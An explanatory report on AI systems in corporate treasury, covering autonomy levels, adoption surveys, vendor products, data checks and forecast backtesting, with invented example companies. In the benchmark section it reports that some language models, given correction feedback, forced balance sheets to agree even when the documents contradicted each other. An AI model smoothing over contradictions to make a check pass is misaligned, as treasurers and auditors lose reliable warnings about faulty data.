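# AI in corporate treasury: decision support, autonomous management, and who answers for the decisions

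## What a corporate treasury decides and what AI systems do there

A corporate treasury is the department of a non-bank company that manages its cash, borrowing, short-term investments and financial risks. Its staff make sure the company can pay wages and suppliers on the right day, spare money earns interest, and a swing in an exchange rate doesn't wipe out the profit on a sale. A mid-sized company may have three or four people doing this work. Banks and software companies now sell treasuries AI systems that forecast cash and recommend what to do in response, and a few can also act on those recommendations.

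The work is easiest to follow in one company over one day. Ferncliff Pumps is invented, and so are all its numbers.

### A day at Ferncliff

Ferncliff makes industrial pumps in Ohio, sells them in the United States and Germany, and keeps fourteen accounts at four banks. At eight on Monday morning an analyst collects the balances, which total $31.2 million in the dollar accounts and €8 million in the euro accounts, or $8.8 million at $1.10 to the euro. Ferncliff's cash position, meaning the money it holds now across all its accounts and currencies, is therefore $40 million.

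The analyst then makes a liquidity forecast, an estimate of the cash that will come in and go out over the coming days or weeks. She expects customers to pay $22 million by Thursday. Ferncliff must pay suppliers $27 million, staff $9 million and the tax office $6 million by then. So Thursday's balance should be 40 + 22 − 42 = $20 million.

Ferncliff's board has set a minimum cash buffer of $25 million, so the company will be $5 million short until the following Monday, when a large customer should pay $12 million. The treasurer can draw $5 million from a credit line that a bank has already agreed to. Borrowing it for four days at 6% a year costs about $3,300. In a week with surplus cash, she would put the extra into a safe, short-term investment, such as government bills or a money market fund.

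The loan is cheap, and it would still be fairly cheap if the big customer paid a week late. A forecast error could matter much more. If $8 million of the expected $22 million doesn't arrive by Thursday, cash before the loan falls to $12 million. A treasurer who borrowed exactly the $5 million needed under the forecast then has $17 million, well under her buffer.

After lunch the treasurer reviews a €10 million invoice that a German customer owes Ferncliff in ninety days. The invoice is an exposure, an amount whose value to the company changes with an exchange rate, an interest rate or a commodity price. It is worth $11 million at today's rate, but would be worth $10.4 million if the euro fell to $1.04. To hedge some of that risk, she signs a forward contract with a bank, agreeing to sell €7 million in ninety days at a rate fixed now, say $1.10. If the euro does fall to $1.04, Ferncliff loses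 $600,000 on the invoice and gains $420,000 on the contract. If it rises by the same six cents, Ferncliff gains $600,000 on the invoice but loses $420,000 on the contract. If the customer cancels, Ferncliff must still deliver €7 million to the bank, and the contract becomes a bet on the euro because there is no invoice for it to offset.

Finally, a clerk prepares the day's supplier payments, the treasurer checks and approves them in the bank's portal, and the bank sends the money. Someone in the accounting department records the payments and matches them against the bank statement the next morning.

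Ferncliff's treasurer makes these choices under a treasury policy, which the board approves. The policy lists the instruments she may use, the limits on each, the banks she may deal with (her counterparties) and the people who may approve what. It allows forwards but not options, caps deposits at $15 million with any one bank, and tells her to hedge between 50% and 80% of confirmed foreign orders. She can borrow up to $20 million on her own signature. To borrow more, she needs approval from the chief financial officer (CFO). She has discretion within these limits. The €7 million she hedged is 70% of the order, but she could have chosen 55%.

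The policy also requires segregation of duties, the rule that no single person or system may start, approve and record the same transaction. A clerk who could do all three could invent a supplier, pay it and write an entry that hides the theft. The rule becomes harder to follow when a company buys one system sold as able to do everything.

### Rules, forecasting models and agents

Sellers use the word "AI" for several quite different kinds of treasury software.

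The oldest and simplest kind follows fixed rules. If Ferncliff wants to keep no more than €8 million in Germany, it can ask its bank for an automatic sweep that moves any excess to the main account every evening. Siemens has a more elaborate version. According to Global Finance's *How Autonomous Treasury Speeds Cash Visibility*, the company adopted J.P. Morgan's programmable payments in late 2023. The system pulls money from a central pool when a local account drops below a set threshold, and it moves funds into an account only when a payment falls due, so Siemens can keep its local balances close to zero.

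People at Siemens approved the sweep rule once, and it has run since without anyone approving each of those transfers. Sweeps have worked this way for a long time, and banks already settle their own small, non-urgent payments by predefined rules (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*). A person who reads a sweep rule knows in advance exactly what it will do for any balance, but that isn't true of the newer systems.

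A forecasting model is a statistical or machine-learning system that outputs numbers and takes no action. Ferncliff's might learn from three years of invoices that one customer always pays nine days late, and move that customer's expected payment to the following week. Villasis-Wallraff, a Deutsche Bank manager, told the payments news site PYMNTS in 2024 that such models use clients' past behaviour and market variables to predict when they will pay. She also described models that sort bank transactions into categories, and models that recommend funding, hedging and investment decisions to fit a company's policy and appetite for risk. These recommendations take effect only if the treasurer acts on them.

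An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that plans steps and uses tools, which may include tools for taking action. Someone at Ferncliff could give it a goal in plain English, such as keeping the company above its buffer this week as cheaply as possible. The agent might then fetch the balances, run the forecasting model, compare the credit line with other ways of raising the money, and fill in the loan request. Whether it can also submit the request depends on the permissions Ferncliff has given it. With different permissions, the same language model could be limited to writing memos at one company and able to borrow millions at another.

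Kyriba, which sells treasury software, built its agents on Anthropic's model Claude. A Kyriba executive told Global Finance that the agents write summaries and explanations and flag anomalies. Anything that could affect payments, liquidity or risk still needs the platform's ordinary approvals, so the agents have less power to move money than an automatic cash sweep does.

### Five levels of autonomy

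It helps to have a scale for how much a system is allowed to do, separate from how clever it is. Aldasoro and Desai, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks), adapt a five-level scale from earlier work by Bornet and colleagues. They wrote it for cash managers at banks, who settle large payments with other banks in real time through systems such as Fedwire, but it is fairly easy to apply to companies like Ferncliff.

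| Level | At a bank, in Aldasoro and Desai | At Ferncliff | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Rule-based alerts and balance queries; the manager makes every decision | An alert warns that cash will fall below $25 million | Decision support |
| 2. Assistant | Recommendations from data; the manager carries them out | The system recommends borrowing $5 million; the treasurer draws the loan | Decision support |
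| 3. Operator | Predefined workflows run without a human trigger | The nightly sweep moves euros above €8 million | Bounded autonomy |
| 4. Actor | The system changes payment priorities or liquidity strategy as conditions change, within a manager's risk limits | The system chooses whether, when and how much to borrow, up to $10 million | Bounded autonomy |
| 5. Agent | The system runs whole processes from end to end with minimal oversight | The system forecasts, borrows, hedges and pays; the treasurer reads a report | Autonomous management |

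The last column is this report's addition, not Aldasoro and Desai's. In decision support, the system forecasts or recommends, and a person decides and triggers every action. In bounded autonomy, the system acts within limits that people set, without needing approval for each action. In autonomous management, the system decides on and carries out treasury actions from end to end with minimal human involvement.

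One could reasonably group the levels differently. The middle group is probably the most debatable, because levels 3 and 4 differ a lot. At level 3 a person decides in advance what the software will do, while at level 4 people decide only what it must not do and the system chooses within those limits. They are grouped together because in both cases the money moves before anyone has reviewed the specific transaction, and a treasurer or auditor has to plan for that.

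The word "agent" is also ambiguous. It is the name of level 5, but people also call almost any language model with tools an AI agent, and Aldasoro and Desai ran most of their experiments on "AI agents" at level 2. An AI agent in the ordinary sense can be at any of the five levels. This matters for the adoption figures because a company that tells a pollster it uses "agentic AI" has said very little about whether the software can move its money.

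### How many companies use these systems

PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (21 October 2026) reports that the share of finance teams using generative AI to manage cash flow rose from 16% to 80% in a year. Generative AI means systems that produce text or other content, such as chatbots. The share using agentic AI for the same purpose was 5%, compared with 6% in 2025. When respondents named the biggest influence on their cash flow decisions, 28% chose AI-generated insights and 29% chose ordinary dashboards.

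These figures most likely come from the October 2026 edition of PYMNTS Intelligence's *Time to Cash™*, made with J.P. Morgan, which sells treasury services to companies. That edition surveyed 100 CFOs at US companies, so 5% would be five people. Even with a perfectly random sample, that result is consistent with a true share of about 2% to 11%, so the drop from 6% to 5% is not evidence of a real decline, and the survey could have missed a modest rise.

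Sampling error can't explain a jump from 16% to 80%, but a change in who answered might explain part of it. The 2025 edition drew on 375 US CFOs, according to PYMNTS's *How Strategic Mover CFOs Spent 2025 Solving Cash’s First-Mile Problem*, and had different partners, Bottomline and FIS, both of which sell payment or treasury software. PYMNTS Intelligence states in that edition that it kept full editorial control. It also reports that the share of companies with any kind of AI tool for cash flow rose from 70% in 2025 to 94% in 2026, which makes the jump look less dramatic. If the two years are comparable, at most 30% of companies had no AI tool for cash flow in 2025, so a good part of the rise must have come from companies that already used an older kind of AI and added a chatbot.

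Small changes in a survey question change the results considerably. In December 2025, PYMNTS Intelligence (2025) reported that 45% of CFOs used AI to monitor working capital and cash flows. It had asked about much the same activity for the edition with the 70% figure, published two months earlier.

Treasurers seem less enthusiastic about AI than CFOs. EuroFinance, which its partner describes as a research and trade association, surveyed corporate treasurers with support from Treasury Intelligence Solutions (TIS), which sells cash management software. TIS (2026) announced in July that 46% of treasurers were evaluating AI, while 47% knew that AI could forecast cash but had no immediate plans to adopt it. These figures can be consistent with 80% of finance teams using generative AI for cash flow, because a CFO could count an analyst who asks a chatbot to summarize a cash report, even if the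 company's treasurer has not adopted AI for forecasting.

The survey result on agents furthest from PYMNTS's 5% comes from Strategic Treasurer, an advisory firm. It found that 22% of companies already used agentic AI, and 18% of respondents reported it in their own treasury or finance department, according to CTMfile's *Agentic AI*. Strategic Treasurer owns CTMfile, so it is publicising its own research. The gap between 18% and 5% is probably due largely to scope. PYMNTS's figure is for cash flow management, while the early uses that CTMfile lists are reporting why a forecast missed, working through queues of exceptions, retrieving audit trails, and paying invoices. Only the last of these moves money, and a person has already approved the invoices.

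Other surveys cover what people would allow AI to do. In April 2026, OvationCXM, which sells software to connect companies' agents to their banks, had a panel company question 522 US finance professionals. Of these, 72% said they would let agentic AI act in their banking workflows "if it were secure and compliant" (OvationCXM, 2026). That answer depends heavily on the condition, and whether such a system is secure is in dispute. In *The PYMNTS Agentic Edge Index*, a November 2026 study of large US companies by PYMNTS Intelligence, 89% already used agentic AI somewhere in the business, but only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. A year earlier, PYMNTS Intelligence's *How Agentic AI Went From Zero to CFO Test Runs* (2025) found CFOs keen on agents for planning and reporting, wary of them in treasury, and mostly unready to let them start a payment.

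None of these surveys is good enough to give a precise figure, and most were backed by companies with something to sell. But they all show that far more companies use AI to read, summarise and forecast than let it act on cash.

### PayPal's assistant

The best-described real case is PayPal. *Inside PayPal's treasury transformation* (Buchholz, 2026) doesn't claim that AI manages the company's money, even though it is a friendly source, published in the client magazine of Deutsche Bank, one of PayPal's main banks. PYMNTS's summary described a conversational AI agent in treasury operations covering $53 billion, which makes it sound as if a chatbot were running one of the larger pools of corporate money in the world.

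PayPal's treasury manages $53 billion, of which about $13.5 billion is the company's own cash and $39.5 billion belongs to customers. When Can Balcioglu became group treasurer in 2022, core processes ran on spreadsheets, and his team used only 10 to 20% of the functions in its treasury management system, the central software for balances, payments and hedges. Over the following years, the team moved the daily cash position onto that system in every region, retired 90 spreadsheets and saved about 1,700 hours a year, a little less than one full-time job. Automated visibility of balances rose from 78% to nearly 100% across roughly 1,000 accounts. About 80% of some 3,000 wire transfers a month now go through without manual handling.

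All of that came from tidying up and ordinary automation. According to Buchholz, the AI came later, and the clean-up made it possible. Balcioglu describes agentic AI that can instruct other systems and start tasks, and he gives three examples. The one already in use is an assistant that lets staff ask questions about treasury data in plain language, such as the company's exposure in one country over a given period, and builds dashboards on request. In July 2026, an agent for assessing counterparties' creditworthiness was nearly complete, and one for opening and closing bank accounts was still being designed.

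On the five-level scale, the live assistant ranks as a tool, or at most an assistant. It reads data about $53 billion, but Buchholz's account doesn't say it can move any of the money. PayPal is also an unusual company to generalise from. Its treasury supports trading in more than 160 currency pairs, and it has in-house technical staff that Ferncliff could never afford. By contrast, Coalition Greenwich, a research firm, finds that about one in five large corporates still use spreadsheets and manual processes, roughly as PayPal's treasury did before the clean-up.

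### What banks and software companies sell

Most products on sale in late 2026 are at the same low levels, whatever their names suggest. Bank of America's CashPro suite forecasts cash, scores a client's fraud security and, since September, compares a company's payment efficiency with its peers'. *Bank of America wants AI to do treasury's grunt work* (Estrada, 2026) quotes a CashPro executive as saying that the bank was "not necessarily seeing companies restructure their teams" as a result. Clients mainly want to free people from manual work. *FIS Wants to Help CFOs Forecast Cash Flow With Agentic AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the financial software company FIS launched FIS Agentic Insights in October, for collections, liquidity, risk and cash flow.

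Other sellers aim higher. HighRadius has released 186 agents for finance departments and wants all its products to be "fully autonomous" by 2027, Global Finance reports. The company defines that as a process that is at least 90% "touchless" from end to end, and claims to have already reached 90% in cash forecasting and in matching customer payments to invoices. That figure measures how often people touch a process, not how much authority the software has, since software that forecasts cash without human help still only produces a forecast. The accounting firm PwC and OpenAI offer agents for payments, treasury and other finance work. *PwC, OpenAI Prep AI Treasury Agents* (Crosdale, 2026) says these agents execute and coordinate while PwC's employees supervise. If "execute" includes sending money, that would be level 3 or above, but how much this means in practice depends on what the supervisors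 see and whether they see it before the money leaves.

The technology to go further is on the market, but most companies have not yet used it on their cash. At Ferncliff, the issue is Thursday's $5 million. The software can forecast the shortfall, compare the ways to cover it and fill in the loan request, and with one more permission it could draw the loan. Should the treasurer still make that decision, or may the system make it within limits the board has set? Who answers for the loan if the forecast was wrong?

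## Checking the data before relying on a forecast

A cash forecast can be wrong because events turned out differently than expected, or because some of the input data was already wrong when the software ran. Treasurers can fix data errors before they act on the forecast. These errors matter more when a system turns the forecast straight into a recommendation, because fewer people look at the numbers in between.

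### A receipt counted twice

Maas, another invented company, is a Dutch furniture maker. On Monday morning it has €17 million in the bank. Its system forecasts €10 million in customer receipts and €9 million in payments by Friday, so Friday's cash should be 17 + 10 − 9 = €18 million. Maas's minimum cash buffer is €15 million, so the system recommends investing the spare €3 million.

One customer, a hotel chain, paid €4 million late last Friday. That money is already part of the €17 million, but nobody in accounting has matched the payment to its invoice. The invoice still looks unpaid, so the system counts the €4 million again in the €10 million it expects. The true forecast is 17 + 6 − 9 = €14 million. Maas will be €1 million short of its buffer, or €4 million short if it invests €3 million.

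The bank balance agrees with the bank statement and the invoice is real, so each source looks fine on its own. The mistake shows up only when someone compares the unpaid invoices with the payments already received. A better forecasting model wouldn't help and could make things worse. A model trained on the hotel chain's record of always paying on time would assign a high probability to a second payment that won't arrive.

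An error range wouldn't have prevented Maas's shortfall either. If its weekly forecasts were usually within €2 million, the system would report a range of €16 million to €20 million. A cautious treasurer would then invest only €1 million, so that even €16 million would cover both the investment and the buffer. She would still end the week €2 million below the buffer.

### Nine checks, in order

Most of these checks are ordinary accounting and older than AI. The order matters because later checks rely on earlier ones. For example, nobody can spot a receipt counted twice if data from the account that received it hasn't arrived.

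| Check | Fault it finds | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every account has reported | A missing account, or yesterday's balance standing in for today's | Stop and get the balance from the bank |
| 2. Balances agree with bank statements | The treasury system and the bank disagree about the cash in an account | Stop until someone explains the difference |
| 3. Nothing appears twice | A receipt in both the bank balance and the expected inflows | Stop, remove the duplicate and rerun the forecast |
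| 4. Currency and sign are right | £2 million that appears as €2 million, or a payment that appears as a receipt | Stop, correct the item and rerun |
| 5. Cut-off dates agree | Bank data from this morning alongside an invoice list from Friday noon | Stop if a large item could fall in the gap; otherwise widen the range |
| 6. Intercompany items cancel | One subsidiary expects €2 million from another that has no plan to pay it | Stop if the mismatch could change the recommendation; otherwise widen the range |
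| 7. Exchange rates are current | A foreign balance at last week's rate | Update the rate; if that is impossible, widen the range |
| 8. Payment terms are current | A customer now pays after 60 days, but the forecast still assumes 30 | Correct the terms; if nobody knows them yet, widen the range |
| 9. Every number has a source | A figure that nobody can trace to a statement, invoice or contract | Stop if the recommendation depends on it; otherwise leave it out of expected inflows |

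The first check needs a complete list of accounts, and getting them all to report automatically can take years, as it did at PayPal. A sign error throws the forecast off by twice the amount of the payment, so if the system reads a €3 million payment as a receipt, the forecast is €6 million too high. Intercompany items, which are payments between companies in the same group, should add up to zero across the group.

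Whether to stop or widen the range depends mostly on whether the answer already exists. Someone can check in five minutes whether the hotel chain has paid, so it makes no sense to treat that as uncertainty and carry on. A wider range is the honest way to show a real unknown, such as whether a customer will pay a week late.

Whether a fault justifies stopping also depends on its size. Maas's headroom, the gap between its forecast and its buffer, appears to be €3 million. If it holds $5 million at a rate of $1.10 per euro and the rate is 1% out of date, the error is about €45,000, which is too small to justify stopping everything. If it held $100 million and the rate was 3% out, the error would be about €2.7 million, or nearly all the headroom. A sensible rule is to stop whenever the open faults, added together, could use up the headroom. Five faults of €0.8 million each would pass a €3 million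 test individually, but they total €4 million.

A treasurer can also reasonably be stricter about faults that make cash look too high than about faults that make it look too low. If Maas misses an account holding €2 million, it might borrow €2 million it didn't need, which costs about €2,300 for a week at 6%. If it misses a €2 million tax payment, it might not be able to pay wages.

The ninth check depends on data lineage, a record of where each number came from and what has changed it since. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *AI in corporate treasury* advises companies to document it before they scale up AI. At Maas, the record would show that the bank balance dates from Monday morning, while accounting last matched receipts to invoices at noon on Friday. The €4 million arrived between those times, so anyone who saw them side by side would have good reason to check whether it had been counted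 twice.

After a failure, someone also has to find out why it happened. COSO, whose internal control framework auditors use widely, published guidance on generative AI in February 2026. Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI* describes the guidance as recommending, among other things, a log of each problem, its root cause, the correction and the result of a later test. Maas's entry might say that accounting doesn't match receipts on Friday afternoons, and that the system now leaves out any invoice whose exact amount has already reached the bank. Someone would test the correction the following Monday.

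### Evidence from Bayer

The best evidence that such checking is worthwhile comes from the German company Bayer and predates current AI tools. Glaum, Schmidt and Schnürer (2018), in *Processes and Accuracy of Cash Flow Forecasting*, studied forecasts that Bayer's local managers prepared three times a year, with about 62,000 separate items each time. Bayer based its liquidity management and currency hedging on these forecasts. Head office specified the output it wanted but gave no detailed instructions on how to produce it, so managers prepared their forecasts in quite different ways.

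Glaum and colleagues interviewed 20 of these managers in 2015 and measured the forecast errors of their parts of the business. They added up the size of every error, whether the forecast was too high or too low, and divided the sum by the total actual amount. If a manager forecasts supplier invoices of €10 million and €20 million, and the invoices come to €12 million and €18 million, the errors add up to €4 million out of €30 million, or about 13%.

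Forecasts of supplier invoices were more accurate where managers checked their inputs thoroughly and made their own calculations instead of taking other departments' figures at face value. Forecasts of customer receipts were more accurate where managers removed biases from internal targets and checked their output carefully. Where head office managed their cash, some managers used only rough assumptions about payment terms, which is the fault described in the eighth check.

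This is an association in one firm, and checking may not be what improved the forecasts. Managers in smaller, simpler units tended to verify their output more, and those units may be easier to forecast anyway. The researchers also had to use booked invoices instead of cash, because Bayer's systems recorded income and expenses. If a customer received an invoice on time but paid it two months late, the delay wouldn't count as a forecast error. One of the three authors also worked in Bayer's central finance department. Still, the finding about supplier invoices is plausible, and it is relevant to AI because a forecasting model will use incorrect inputs unless someone adds checks to catch them.

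### What treasurers say about their data

Most surveys from 2025 and 2026 report that treasury data is of poor quality. However, they record what people believe, and several come from companies that sell solutions to the problem.

FIS's *UK Finance Leaders Back AI in Cash Management* reports a summer 2026 survey of 100 senior finance directors at large UK companies. FIS sells software that connects the banks such companies use. In the survey, 65% of the directors said that people sometimes make investment decisions without a complete picture of available liquidity, which is roughly the situation at Maas. The directors' teams spent an average of 16.2 hours a week gathering, reconciling and validating cash data, and their companies dealt with an average of 11 banks.

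In NeuGroup's *Treasury's AI Push Runs Into a Familiar Problem* (2026), 57% of treasury teams said that the lack of a single, consistent source of data was holding them back, and data quality was their most common worry about AI tools. More teams reported time savings than better forecasts. That could be because bad data limits AI forecasts, or because the forecasting tools aren't very good.

Crisil Coalition Greenwich goes further and claims a "near-perfect correlation" between data governance and the ability to scale AI. A survey of just over 100 treasurers seems unlikely to establish that, since fewer than one in ten companies used AI in their daily treasury work and only a handful claimed to be deploying it at scale.

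Singh, in *Agentic AI could improve corporate cash forecast accuracy to 90%*, reports a claim by the consultancy EY India that companies with automated workflows match 80% to 90% of items in reconciliation without human help. If that percentage measures the number of items and not their value, it could be much less reassuring than it sounds. Maas could match 90% of its receipts and still leave the €4 million one unmatched.

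### Whether language models can do the checking

Researchers have measured how well language models do similar checking, but on accounting records, not in a treasury.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on bundles of invented invoices, bank statements and contracts, asking for the accounting entries and a final balance sheet. Of the 710 cases, 230 contained a planted contradiction, which the model was supposed to name and then refuse to produce a balance sheet. GPT-5, the best model, got the balance sheet exactly right in 46% of the other 480 cases.

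Several of the planted faults resemble the checks above:

| Fault in FinBalance | Models that named it correctly |
|---|---|
| A bank statement's closing balance conflicts with its listed activity | 98% |
| A transfer between two banks has different amounts at each end | 97% |
| A statement's opening or closing balance conflicts with its transactions | 73% |
| A document's exchange rate conflicts with the rate notice | 72% |
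| Two documents use the same reference for incompatible transactions | 68% |

Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so the differences among the last three could easily be chance. The gap between 98% and 73% is much too big to be chance, even though the two faults sound nearly the same, so a treasurer can't assume that a model that catches one version of a mistake will catch another. These scores are a little harsh for this purpose, because a model that noticed a problem but misnamed it scored nothing, and noticing is enough to stop a recommendation. Across all the faults, models named the contradiction correctly 72% of the time and noticed it 80% of the time, but missing one in five is still a lot.

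Models did badly at showing where their numbers came from. In a smaller set of cases, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries where it had the right account and amount, and firmer instructions to cite properly barely helped. A model's citations are therefore a poor substitute for data lineage. The software should record the source when it copies a number from a bank file.

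Tumpati and colleagues also had ordinary software recalculate each balance sheet from the model's own entries and report any differences. With one chance to revise, three models got 30 to 33 percentage points more balance sheets exactly right. But Claude Haiku 4.5's success at naming contradictions fell by 52 points, and Qwen 3 235B's fell by 17. The feedback seems to have pushed them to make the totals agree even when the documents contradicted each other. A treasury should therefore run its checks before it asks a model to reconcile anything, and the model shouldn't be able to clear a failed check.

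False alarms are a problem too. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) took annual statements from 43 large US companies, planted errors in some copies and gave models a checklist for finding them. Nine of the fourteen complete runs flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements as wrong. If a checker did that every morning, staff would soon ignore it. The best-calibrated run flagged none of the 43 clean statements and caught every planted error, but its detection rate fell to 79% when the figures were rounded, as they are in real statements. With only 43 clean statements tested, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 7%, or one needless stop every three weeks at a company that forecasts each working day. Panda thinks the checklist itself encouraged some of the false alarms, so a different prompt might do better.

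Models can also misstate numbers that appear in the documents they are given. *FAITH* (2025) tested this on annual reports and found that smaller open-source models scored near zero on calculations involving several figures.

Many of the models in these tests were small or are now old, and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting in FinBalance, so the best current models would probably do better. But FinBalance's documents were much cleaner than real ones. *Finch* tests models on 172 finance workflows (384 tasks) drawn from real company files, including Enron's. The strongest model tested, GPT 5.1 Pro, passed 38.4% of the workflows. People make mistakes too, and *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) cites a Gartner survey in which 18% of financial practitioners make errors daily.

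Ordinary code can handle most of the nine checks without a language model. Comparing a balance with a statement, or searching for an unpaid invoice whose amount has already arrived, is simple work that code does the same way every morning. A language model is more useful for checking payment terms, because a customer may have asked by email to change to 60 days. If the model changes the forecast because of that email, the treasurer should be able to open and read it.

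## Testing a liquidity forecast

Even with clean data, a forecast can miss because customers pay late or orders fall through. A treasurer can't know how wrong this Friday's forecast will be, but she can run a backtest to see how wrong the same method would have been on a hundred earlier Fridays. The arithmetic is easy, and the main difficulty is excluding information that wasn't available when each forecast would have been made.

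### Replaying old Mondays

Brenner, a third invented company, makes ski bindings in Austria. Its treasurer wants to know how well a new model would have forecast each Friday's cash over the past two years. She goes back to a Monday in October 2024, gives the model only the data Brenner had that morning, and compares its forecast with the cash Brenner had on the Friday. Then she moves forward a week, retrains the model with the extra week of data, and repeats the comparison. Forecasters call this a rolling-origin test because the starting date keeps moving.

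Recreating a past forecast is difficult when the records have since changed. Suppose a ski shop's payment to Brenner was due on 10 October 2024, and on the 20th the shop asked to pay in December instead. A clerk changed the due date in the invoice list. If the treasurer runs her test on today's copy of that list, the forecast for 7 October will correctly leave the payment out, but only because it uses information nobody had until the 20th. The test will then make the model look more accurate than it is in use. She needs the list as it stood on 7 October, or a log of every change. A company with neither can start saving a copy every day and, in the meantime, backtest on bank statements, which aren't rewritten later.

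Choosing between models can also leak future information into the test. If the treasurer tries forty versions and keeps the one with the smallest error over the two years, some of its lead is luck. She should choose a version using the first year and test it on the second.

A model's errors mean little without something to compare them with. The cheapest comparison is a naive forecast, such as "Friday's cash will be the same as last Friday's". For a seasonal business like Brenner, the change in cash over the same week last year might be a better guess. The treasurer should also test the forecast her own staff already make, and an average of theirs and the model's. Here are four of Brenner's Fridays, in millions of euros:

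| | Actual cash | Naive | Treasurer | Model | Average of treasurer and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 1 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Friday 2 | 14 | 10 | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| Friday 3 | 8 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Friday 4 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 9 | 11.5 |
| Mean absolute error | | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bias | | 0 | −2 | +1.5 | −0.25 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. The treasurer missed by €2 million, €1 million, €3 million and €2 million, so her mean absolute error is €2 million. Bias is the average of actual minus forecast, with the signs left in. A negative bias means Brenner tends to end up with less cash than forecast.

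The naive forecast is the worst of the four, although it has no bias because its large errors in each direction cancel out. The treasurer and the model tie on mean absolute error, but the treasurer's forecast was too high every time, which is more dangerous than being too low. The average of their two forecasts does best because their errors partly offset each other. Averaging wouldn't help in a week when both missed the same late payment.

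Subtracting €2 million from each of the treasurer's forecasts would cut her mean absolute error to €0.5 million, lower than any error in the table. But nobody knew on the first Monday that €2 million was the right amount to subtract. A fair test would estimate the correction from far more than four earlier weeks.

### How low cash could fall

An average error doesn't tell the treasurer whether cash might drop below the minimum buffer. For that she needs a forecast quantile, the amount that cash will fall below with a given probability. Cash should end up below the 5th percentile about one week in twenty.

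Suppose Brenner's forecast for Friday is €12 million and its buffer is €5 million. Over a hundred past weeks, the errors have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of €4 million. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the 5th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations below the forecast:

12 − 1.645 × 4 = €5.4 million

That is above the buffer, so the treasurer does nothing.

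She could also skip the bell curve and sort the hundred past errors from worst to best. If the fifth worst was €8 million below the forecast, the 5th percentile is 12 − 8 = €4 million. At that level, Brenner would be €1 million short of its buffer, even though the forecast and the standard deviation haven't changed. A week's loan would cover the gap cheaply.

The two answers differ because Brenner's errors are lopsided. In most weeks slightly more cash arrives than forecast, but every couple of months a large chain of shops pays late and leaves a big shortfall. A bell curve is symmetrical, so it can't represent that. Some evidence suggests that real cash flows don't fit a bell curve either. In *Empirical analysis of daily cash flow time series and its implications*, Salas-Molina, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2016) studied small and medium companies and found that the usual assumptions,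 including normality, hardly ever held. They studied cash flows, not forecast errors, but a forecast that misses a large late payment is wrong by the whole payment.

Only a handful of bad weeks determine the sorted list's 5th percentile. With a hundred errors, the true value could easily lie anywhere between the second worst and the tenth worst. Each horizon also needs its own list, because errors four weeks ahead are usually larger than errors four days ahead. The treasurer should then count how often cash ends below the forecast 5th percentile. If that happens one week in eight, rather than about one in twenty, the range is too narrow.

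Choosing 5% is a policy decision. A 5% chance every week means falling below the buffer two or three times a year, which may be fine for a company with a credit line but alarming for one without. A more cautious board might ask for the 1st percentile, but a hundred weeks of history is barely enough to estimate it. The board should also be clear about what the buffer is for, because if it chose €5 million to absorb forecast errors, keeping the 5th percentile above €5 million guards against the same errors twice.

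### What "90% accurate" could mean

EY India's claim that AI agents could bring forecast accuracy to 90% lacks most of this detail. EY's *From spreadsheet heroics to autonomous treasury* (2026) applies the figure to "30/60/90-day liquidity" but gives no error measure or level of aggregation, either of which can change the figure greatly.

Take a group with two subsidiaries that starts April with €100 million. It expects each subsidiary to receive €30 million and the group to pay out €65 million, so it forecasts €95 million at the end of the month. One subsidiary actually receives €20 million, the other receives €38 million, and payments come to €71 million. The group ends April with €87 million. If accuracy means 100% minus the error as a share of the actual amount, the treasurer can choose from these figures:

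| What she measures | Forecast | Actual | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total receipts | €60m | €58m | 97% |
| Month-end cash | €95m | €87m | 91% |
| Receipts, adding up each subsidiary's error | €30m and €30m | €20m and €38m | 69% |
| Net cash flow | −€5m | −€13m | 38% |

All four figures describe the same forecast. The 97% arises because one subsidiary's shortfall and the other's surplus nearly cancel, which doesn't help if the first subsidiary can't use the second one's cash. The 91% is only six points better than the 85% scored by a naive forecast that cash will stay at €100 million. A company that holds a lot of cash compared with its inflows and outflows will always look easy to forecast on this measure.

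EY also puts the typical variance of spreadsheet forecasts at more than 20%. An accuracy of 90% is an improvement on that only if both figures use the same measure over the same horizon. The comparison matters because EY expects better forecasts to let companies hold smaller cash buffers. A buffer has to cover the worst weeks, and a treasurer can't judge how bad those are from an average accuracy of 90%, however it is defined.

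### Whether better forecasts save money

The best-known attempt to estimate the value of forecast accuracy is *Empowering cash managers to achieve cost savings by improving predictive accuracy*, by Salas-Molina, Martin and colleagues (2016). They simulated decisions using actual daily net cash flows from two Spanish textile companies, covering 2,717 and 1,218 working days, or roughly eleven and five years. They trained four models on at least the oldest 65% of the days, forecast up to 100 days ahead, then moved forward a day and repeated the process.

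The score is the model's squared error divided by the squared error of a forecast that always predicts the average flow. A score of 1 means the model is no more accurate than that forecast.

| Model | What it uses | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Flows on previous days | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Regression | Day of the month and day of the week | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Radial basis functions | Similarity to groups of past days | 0.88 | 0.93 |
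| Random forest | Many decision trees built on the calendar | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Previous days' flows were useless on their own, but the calendar helped, probably because wages, taxes and many supplier bills fall due on regular dates. At the first company, an ordinary regression improved the forecast nearly as much as the random forest did. The scores use squared errors, which makes the gains look larger than they are. A score of 0.68 means the typical error was about 18% smaller, and a score of 0.93 means it was about 4% smaller.

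Salas-Molina and colleagues then simulated a simple policy that moved cash in or out of the account whenever the balance reached a limit. They charged for idle cash, for transfers and, heavily, for overdrafts. Compared with always predicting the average, the best model cut costs by 54% to 72% at the first company and 44% to 52% at the second, depending on how thin a safety margin the policy kept. In money, that was €182 to €2,034 a day at the first company and €135 to €686 at the second. (The €320,000 a year in the paper's introduction is an illustration of how to value accuracy, and nobody should quote it as a result.)

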